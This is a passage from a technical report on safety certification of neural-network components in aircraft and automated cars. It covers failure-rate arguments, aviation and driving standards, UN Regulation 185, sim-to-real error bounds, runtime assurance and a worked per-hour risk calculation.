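Engineers disagree about whether a neural network should be assigned a failure probability or, like other software, only an assurance level. The slides on the draft ED-324 support both views. They describe a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, with no failure rate, but they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds while accepting some error.

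The case against using a failure probability starts from the fact that a trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so it doesn't fail at random. Its error rate depends on how often difficult images turn up, and therefore on the operating conditions as well as the network. For example, the runway detector's estimated failure probability changed greatly with the assumed spread of approach angles.

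Putting a neural network's miss rate into a fault tree is risky because the network's failures may not be independent of other failures in the tree. Suppose two networks each miss an obstacle on one approach in 10,000. If the engineer treats their misses as independent, the calculated rate of joint misses is one in 100 million approaches. If low sun causes both networks to miss, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

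Supporters of using a probability reply that a network that recognises runways will always get some images wrong, and that nobody can write a specification complete enough to call the network "correct". Designers can't tell from a careful development process whether the network misses one runway in ten or one in 10,000, and they need to know this to decide what backup the aircraft requires. The FAA leans towards this view, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to provide evidence that the finished system meets them.

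Whether to judge a network as correct or incorrect, or by its error rate, seems to depend on what the network does. A network that copies an advisory table can be called correct or incorrect because the table is an exact reference, so engineers can check each entry and correct or block every mismatch. A runway detector has no such reference, so a measured error rate is the best available description of its performance. Engineers should report that rate with the conditions it applies to, and should multiply it by another network's rate only if they have evidence that the two networks fail independently.

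Failure rates are also harder to confirm for software whose failure would be more severe. Level C corresponds to a limit of one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Confirming that takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fast and accurate simulator could provide. Level A requires 3 billion hours, which is not feasible, and neither EASA nor the draft standard yet permits learned components at that level.

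### What driving standards require

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in electronics and software. It does not cover a crash in which the brakes, cameras and computer all work as designed, but the car is going too fast to stop for a child who steps out from behind a van. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, about one in 100 million per hour at the strictest level, but controls software through the development process, much as aviation does.

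ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers change the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios or restrict its use to avoid them. They search for unknown ones through simulation and test driving until the evidence suggests that few remain. The company chooses its own acceptance criterion, such as "no more injuries than human drivers cause", and works out how much testing it needs to support a claim that the system meets it.

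UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, is a standard for the safety case. It lists subjects that the safety case must address, including machine learning, simulation and development tools, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. It also requires measurements that would reveal false claims once the cars are on the road. For example, the safety case might claim that an onboard surrogate model underestimates the braking distance on no more than one stop in 10,000. The company would then compare predicted and actual distances across the fleet, and re-examine the safety case if the rate were higher.

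On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, even if a person has to take over outside them. The forum passed two versions:

- **UN Regulation 185** falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and the UK. It is binding on the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals.
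- **The Global Technical Regulation** falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, Canada and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template for national rules.

Sources give different dates for when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives about a month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives members six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026.

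The rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and reports on how the cars perform after release. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided setting a single performance figure. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on these documents and reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

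The human benchmark can be defined in more than one way. A UK proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers compare the car with a reference driver or with expected behaviour. The choice matters for the child behind the van. At 20 mph, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop. If the child steps out 8 m ahead, this reference driver would hit the child, so a car that hit the child at a lower speed would pass the comparison. A comparison based on behaviour could take into account whether a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. A later draft of the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not presume that any single approach is better.

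The EU already had its own approval rules for some fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A note in its technical annex, as adopted in 2022, suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may use other measures. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that criterion would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

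| Rule or standard | Numerical safety target for driving |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | For random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 | Set by the manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | Set by the manufacturer |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours |
| UN Regulation 185 | No single figure; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |

None of these documents requires the planner to use a chance constraint. A company could include one in its safety argument, but it would have to explain how a limit on each plan's probability of violating a constraint relates to injuries per hour.

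### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator has to approve a design before it goes on sale. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. The US voted for the global regulation in June, but that doesn't make it US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that votes for such a regulation is expected to begin its national adoption process, but can then decline to adopt the regulation if it gives its reasons in writing.

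Federal regulators act mainly after a car is on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The inquiry into the Waymo collision near a school in Santa Monica is an example. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit to run a driverless service. Federal law doesn't require a US company to write a safety case, but a company may write one because it finds it useful or wants to sell in Europe.

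The UK will require approval in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act does not specify a collision rate. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Since the UK also belongs to the 1958 agreement, it can apply UN Regulation 185 to a vehicle's technical approval.

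### Surrogates used as development tools

A surrogate used only during engineering work can still cause an accident if engineers trust a wrong answer. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool should be qualified, meaning shown to be dependable enough for its purpose, if a safety-related activity relies on its output without full and independent verification. The level of qualification should match the risk. If someone does verify the output in this way, the tool may need no qualification.

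The same surrogate can fall into either category, depending on how it is used. Shrinah and colleagues ran the obstacle arrangements that their network suggested in the full drone simulator, so an error in the network can't create a false report of a dangerous flight. If an engineer concluded that the remaining arrangements were safe because the network predicted plenty of distance from the obstacles, that conclusion would depend entirely on the network's unchecked predictions.

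In the runway study, Bayesian safety validation produced a list of failures and a failure probability, but only the probability requires trusting the surrogate.

DO-178C already has a similar rule for ordinary tools, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify them. A tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software must meet stricter requirements than one that could only miss an error. For level A software, a tool that could introduce an error needs the highest of five qualification levels. One that could only miss an error needs the lowest level, or the second lowest if engineers use its results to skip other checks.

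The program that trains an on-board network belongs in the strict category if developers rely on it to produce a safe network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires developers to identify the training software but to qualify it only when they claim credit for it, and EASA prefers that they rely on it as little as possible. Developers can test the finished network instead. A tool such as Reluplex, which searches a network for unwanted outputs, can't introduce a fault into the network but could miss one. Its use of rounded arithmetic would be an obvious thing to examine when qualifying it.

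ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars. A tool needs no qualification if it can't introduce or miss a relevant error, or if later checks would very probably catch such an error.

### Simulations and surrogates as test evidence

Regulators have long accepted some calculations in place of physical tests. The FAA lets manufacturers replace certain crash tests of aircraft seats with computer analysis once they have shown that the model reproduces a real test of a similar seat. This works because a new seat is usually similar to one already tested. A simulated drive through a city can differ from a real one in far more ways.

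The UN rules on automated driving therefore require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. Earlier UN guidelines on validating automated driving break credibility into five questions:

1. What can the simulation represent, and what can't it?
2. How closely does it reproduce measured data?
3. Are its code and input data sound?
4. Do its users have the necessary training?
5. Does it suit this driving system and these operating conditions?

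A surrogate complicates the second question, because engineers have to compare it with the simulator and the simulator with a real car. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, a surrogate that matches the simulator perfectly will predict stopping distances that are too short.

A June 2026 proposal to amend the global template, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a surrogate, the scope would presumably include the range of its training data. A network fitted to cars passing the van at 10 to 20 mph will still produce an answer at 30 mph, but its accuracy at that speed is untested. The template combines virtual testing with track and road tests, so an assessor can repeat some simulated scenarios with a real vehicle.

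Regulators are also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. The UK and the European Commission have proposed an approach based on Regulation 185, and carmakers have proposed another. GlobalAutoRegs lists issues left unresolved by a workshop, including how to grade credibility and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. So a manufacturer whose simulated stopping distances might be off by half a metre still has no agreed rule for how much margin to add.

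## Combining planner limits, surrogate errors and test evidence into one safety claim

A planner's risk limit, Δ, caps the probability of failure in the planner's model. The real probability can be higher because the model is never exactly right. A safety claim about the real vehicle therefore also needs an allowance for the difference between the model and reality. This allowance is often larger than Δ, and tightening Δ does not reduce it.

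### Adding the model's error to the limit

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Let M be the distribution of trajectories that the model predicts under the chosen policy, and R the distribution of trajectories that the real vehicle follows under the same policy. Failure is one of the events that the distance covers, so

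**R(failure) ≤ M(failure) + TV(R, M) ≤ Δ + TV(R, M)**

If the distance is 0.001, a Δ of 0.001 guarantees a real failure probability of at most 0.002. Lowering Δ to 0.0001 reduces that bound to 0.0011, and lowering it to 0.00001 reduces the bound to 0.00101. The last step makes the planner ten times stricter but lowers the bound by only 8%. Engineers need the distance for the policy the planner chose, because planners tend to choose plans whose risk the model underestimates.

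Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain apply this bound to a quadrotor in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026). They train its policy on a simplified model in which the quadrotor tilts instantly to the commanded angle. In the fuller model, a separate controller takes time to reach that angle. They prove that the distance over a whole run is at most the sum of the mismatches at each step. With 20 steps and a mismatch of 0.00005 at each, the distance is at most 0.001.

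In the simulations, which included the "real" quadrotor, the vehicle crossed a forbidden boundary only when its tilt controller was slow and poorly damped. With every other setting, it had no violations from 100 starting states, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Training limited the average share of time spent beyond the boundary to about 2.5%, a weaker requirement than the theorem's limit.

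Summing the mismatches gives a useless bound over long periods. An hour of driving at ten steps a second has 36,000 steps, so a mismatch of 0.00005 per step adds up to 1.8, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions still overlap after each step. Their method gives a distance of at most 1 − (1 − 0.00005)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 83%, which is valid but too large to support a safety claim. It is therefore better to bound the failure probability of one short manoeuvre and then multiply by how often the manoeuvre occurs.

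Total variation distance is also a very strict measure. Suppose the car's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the real car runs 0.75 mm closer to the van than the model predicts. The total variation distance at that one moment is 0.001, although the shift would raise a 1% contact probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the model predicts a single exact path, any error can make the total variation distance 1, its maximum.

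Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use a less demanding number, α, which limits only how far the probability of failure in reality can exceed that in the simulator. They add α to the statistical bound from the simulated runs. For 3,000 runs without a failure and an α of 0.5%, the real failure probability is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, and more simulation cannot bring this bound below 0.5%. The engineer has to supply α, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult.

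### Covering the surrogate's error with a margin

Engineers can measure the error of one prediction much more easily than the distance between two distributions. Suppose a surrogate predicts how much room will be left between the car and a pedestrian, and a margin covers its error in 99.9% of manoeuvres. The planner requires the predicted room to exceed the margin with probability at least 1 − Δ. The car can then hit the pedestrian in only two ways:

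- The surrogate's error is larger than the margin, which has a probability of at most 0.001.
- The error is within the margin, but the predicted room is smaller than the margin, which has a probability of at most Δ.

With Δ = 0.0001, the total is at most 0.0011, and the surrogate accounts for 91% of that. A margin that covers 99.99% of manoeuvres would reduce this upper bound to 0.0002. Confirming that coverage with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test manoeuvres with no error beyond the margin, compared with about 3,000 for 99.9% coverage.

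The 99.9% has to cover the whole manoeuvre. If it applies separately to each of 20 time steps, the surrogate could contribute up to 0.02 to the total. It also has to be the share of manoeuvres in which the surrogate's error stays within its margin, not a confidence level. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a margin that varies with the vehicle's state and control input, so it can be narrower where the simulator is more accurate. The probability attached to that margin is the confidence that the margin is valid, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the share of manoeuvres in which the error will exceed the margin.

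### From one encounter to one flight hour

The expected number of failures per hour is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the average failure probability per encounter, even if failures in different encounters are related.

Suppose an aircraft has one encounter every 1,000 flight hours, and the probability of a near mid-air collision in each encounter is at most 0.0011. The rate is then at most 1.1 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours. If one in ten of these is an actual collision, there are at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour. This bound is 22 times ICAO's target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, although ICAO doesn't rely on collision avoidance systems to meet that target.

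Even if Δ were zero, the rate would still be 20 times the target. Meeting the target would require reducing the total failure probability to 0.00005 per encounter, or reducing encounters to one in 22,000 flight hours.

### Testing the whole system directly

Engineers could avoid adding up these terms by testing the finished system until the evidence supports the target. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than US drivers' 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

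Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but Waymo drove those miles on public roads after deciding that its cars were safe enough. Pooling the miles also treats every version of the software as the same system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another t hours. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so a test of practical length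 would miss most of those faults.

### What earlier evidence can save

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have analysed the design, tested the parts and run simulations, and this evidence can act like test hours already completed. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, someone starts by believing that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that person should believe it has an even chance of running 1,001,000. Almost all the confidence comes from the starting belief, which therefore needs good evidence of its own.

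A company's record is seldom enough to show that its next product will meet the target. If its last ten products all met it, and there is no other evidence, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier evidence can still greatly reduce the test driving needed if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which makes the least favourable assumption about everything the earlier evidence does not settle.

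Suppose that, before any driving, engineers are 90% sure their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate. They would then need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is no worse than human drivers, compared with 275 million miles without the earlier evidence. If they start out only 50% sure, they need about 300 million miles, so the earlier evidence does not reduce the driving required.

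Zhao and colleagues conclude that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice. One of them writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

### When the planner and the tester share a simulator

Much of the earlier evidence often comes from simulation. If the planner was built with the same simulator, the test results may contain the same errors as the planner. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator gives tyres too much grip on wet roads. If it does, a planner that relies on it will brake too late in real rain but pass every simulated test, because the simulated car stops in time. After a million clean runs, the chance that the grip is wrong is still 10%, because the runs show only that the planner works in the simulator.

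A second simulator can provide better evidence. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of overestimating grip, independently of the first, and would otherwise expose the late braking. If the planner passes, the chance that the first simulator is wrong falls to about 1.1%. But if the second simulator overestimates grip in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because both use the same published tyre data, the chance falls only to 5.3%.

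Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with software that separate teams write to the same specification. In experiments, using several versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and different teams tend to get the hard ones wrong.

Comparing several simulators has the same limit. *SPiDR* (2025) uses the disagreement among simulators with different settings to bound how far they are from reality, but the bound includes an extra term for mismatch that no setting can remove. For example, if none of the simulators includes black ice, they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

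Faster computers don't solve this either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the program that decides which runs passed can be trusted.

### Checking predictions in the field

Data from real vehicles can expose errors that every simulator shares. Collisions are too rare to check the planner's predictions closely, so engineers can group manoeuvres by the predicted risk of a more common event, such as hard braking. If the planner predicted a 1% chance of hard braking in each of 10,000 manoeuvres, it should occur in about 100 of them. If it occurs in 200, the model underestimates the risk.

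In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a test for a new policy before it controls a real vehicle. A policy already known to be safe drives first, and engineers record its actions and their costs. They give more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This is importance sampling applied to real data, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the simulator that trained the new policy, but with a poor simulator, the test needs more data or rejects more policies.

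The method also covers an unlimited series of updates. If the total chance of ever approving an unsafe policy must stay below 5%, the simplest schedule allows 2.5% for the first update, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%.

However, the safe policy must sometimes take the actions that the new one would take. If it never passes a van at 20 mph, its records contain no evidence about doing so. The weights also multiply over all the actions in a run, so they can become very large. The guarantee requires a known cap on the weights. With a cap of 10, the test needs at least ten times as many clean runs as an ordinary test of the new policy. The guarantee also limits an average cost, which engineers would have to define so that limiting it limits the probability of failure.

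This evidence applies only in conditions like those in which engineers collected it. A car therefore needs a monitor that detects when it is leaving its operational design domain, for example because rain is too heavy or the road isn't on its map. Rueß and Burton (2022) warn in *Safe AI* that the domain can shift over time and produce conditions the designers never considered. A monitor that can check rainfall may still have no way to detect oil on the road.

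### A simple backup controller

*Runtime assurance* lets engineers use a complex planner without trusting every command it gives. A monitor checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. If the command could lead to a state from which a simple backup controller can no longer keep the vehicle safe, the backup takes over. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, sets out this approach for aircraft.

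For a car, the backup could be emergency braking. Rueß and Burton define a *safety envelope*, a set of safe states, and require that braking from any state in the envelope keeps the car inside it. At 20 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 5.7 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The monitor has to intervene while that much clear road remains. Engineers can prove that it will far more easily if the monitor uses a few equations than if it uses a neural network.

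For the hazards that the backup covers, the safety claim then depends on the monitor and the backup. If the surrogate underestimates a risk, the monitor overrides the planner's command, and the car loses time but stays safe.

*RECREG* (2026) applies the same idea to probabilities. The monitor allows an action only if the backup could still keep the risk within a limit afterwards. The check uses a model, and to keep the error in the estimated risk below 0.001 over 100 steps, the model's mismatch at each step can be at most 0.00001.

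A proof about the backup applies to a mathematical model of the car, and the real car may behave differently. On ice, with braking of only 2 m/s², the same car needs 20 m to stop. The monitor may also use the same camera as the planner, and then neither will react to a child the camera misses. Stopping isn't always safe, for example in a motorway lane, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Its backup has to be a manoeuvre such as a climb, which could bring it closer to other traffic.

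### One manoeuvre from start to finish

The table works through a claim about one manoeuvre, in which a car passes a parked van and someone steps out. The figures are invented. The track tests use the complete car and a dummy pedestrian, so late detection of the dummy counts as part of the surrogate's error.

| Step | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted room is smaller than the margin | At most 0.0001 | Proved, for the planner's model |
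| Surrogate's error is larger than the margin | At most 0.001 | Measured: no cases in 3,000 track tests |
| Car hits a person who steps out | At most 0.0011 | Proved, if the lines above are right |
| Someone steps out | At most 1 in 10,000 passes | Measured: 30 cases in 410,000 passes |
| Vans passed per hour | 40 | Measured |
| Collisions per hour | At most 4.4 in a million | Proved, if the lines above are right |
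| Share of collisions that are fatal | 1 in 50 | Assumed |
| Deaths per hour | At most 8.8 in 100 million | Proved, if the lines above are right |

The first line counts as proved only if the planner's method comes with a proof. For a planner such as ConstrainedZero, which estimates failure probability with a neural network, engineers would have to measure the value in that line. The two measured upper bounds each have 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

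The EU's indicative criterion is one death per 10 million hours of operation. This hazard alone would use up 88% of it, leaving 12% for every other way the car could kill someone. If one collision in 20 were fatal instead of one in 50, the death rate from this hazard would be more than twice the criterion.

Making Δ ten times smaller would lower the bound on deaths from 8.8 to 8.1 per 100 million hours. Running 30,000 clean track tests instead of 3,000 would lower it to 1.6.

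The chain also rests on the assumption, not listed in the table, that the track tests represent the roads where the car will drive. Suppose the tests were all on dry or wet tarmac, but one in 100 of the people who step out does so when the road is icy. Without any evidence about ice, the claim has to count all of those cases as collisions, which adds 0.01 to the collision probability of 0.0011. A monitor that keeps the car off icy roads in 95% of those cases would reduce the addition to 0.0005, but engineers would also have to measure that 95%.
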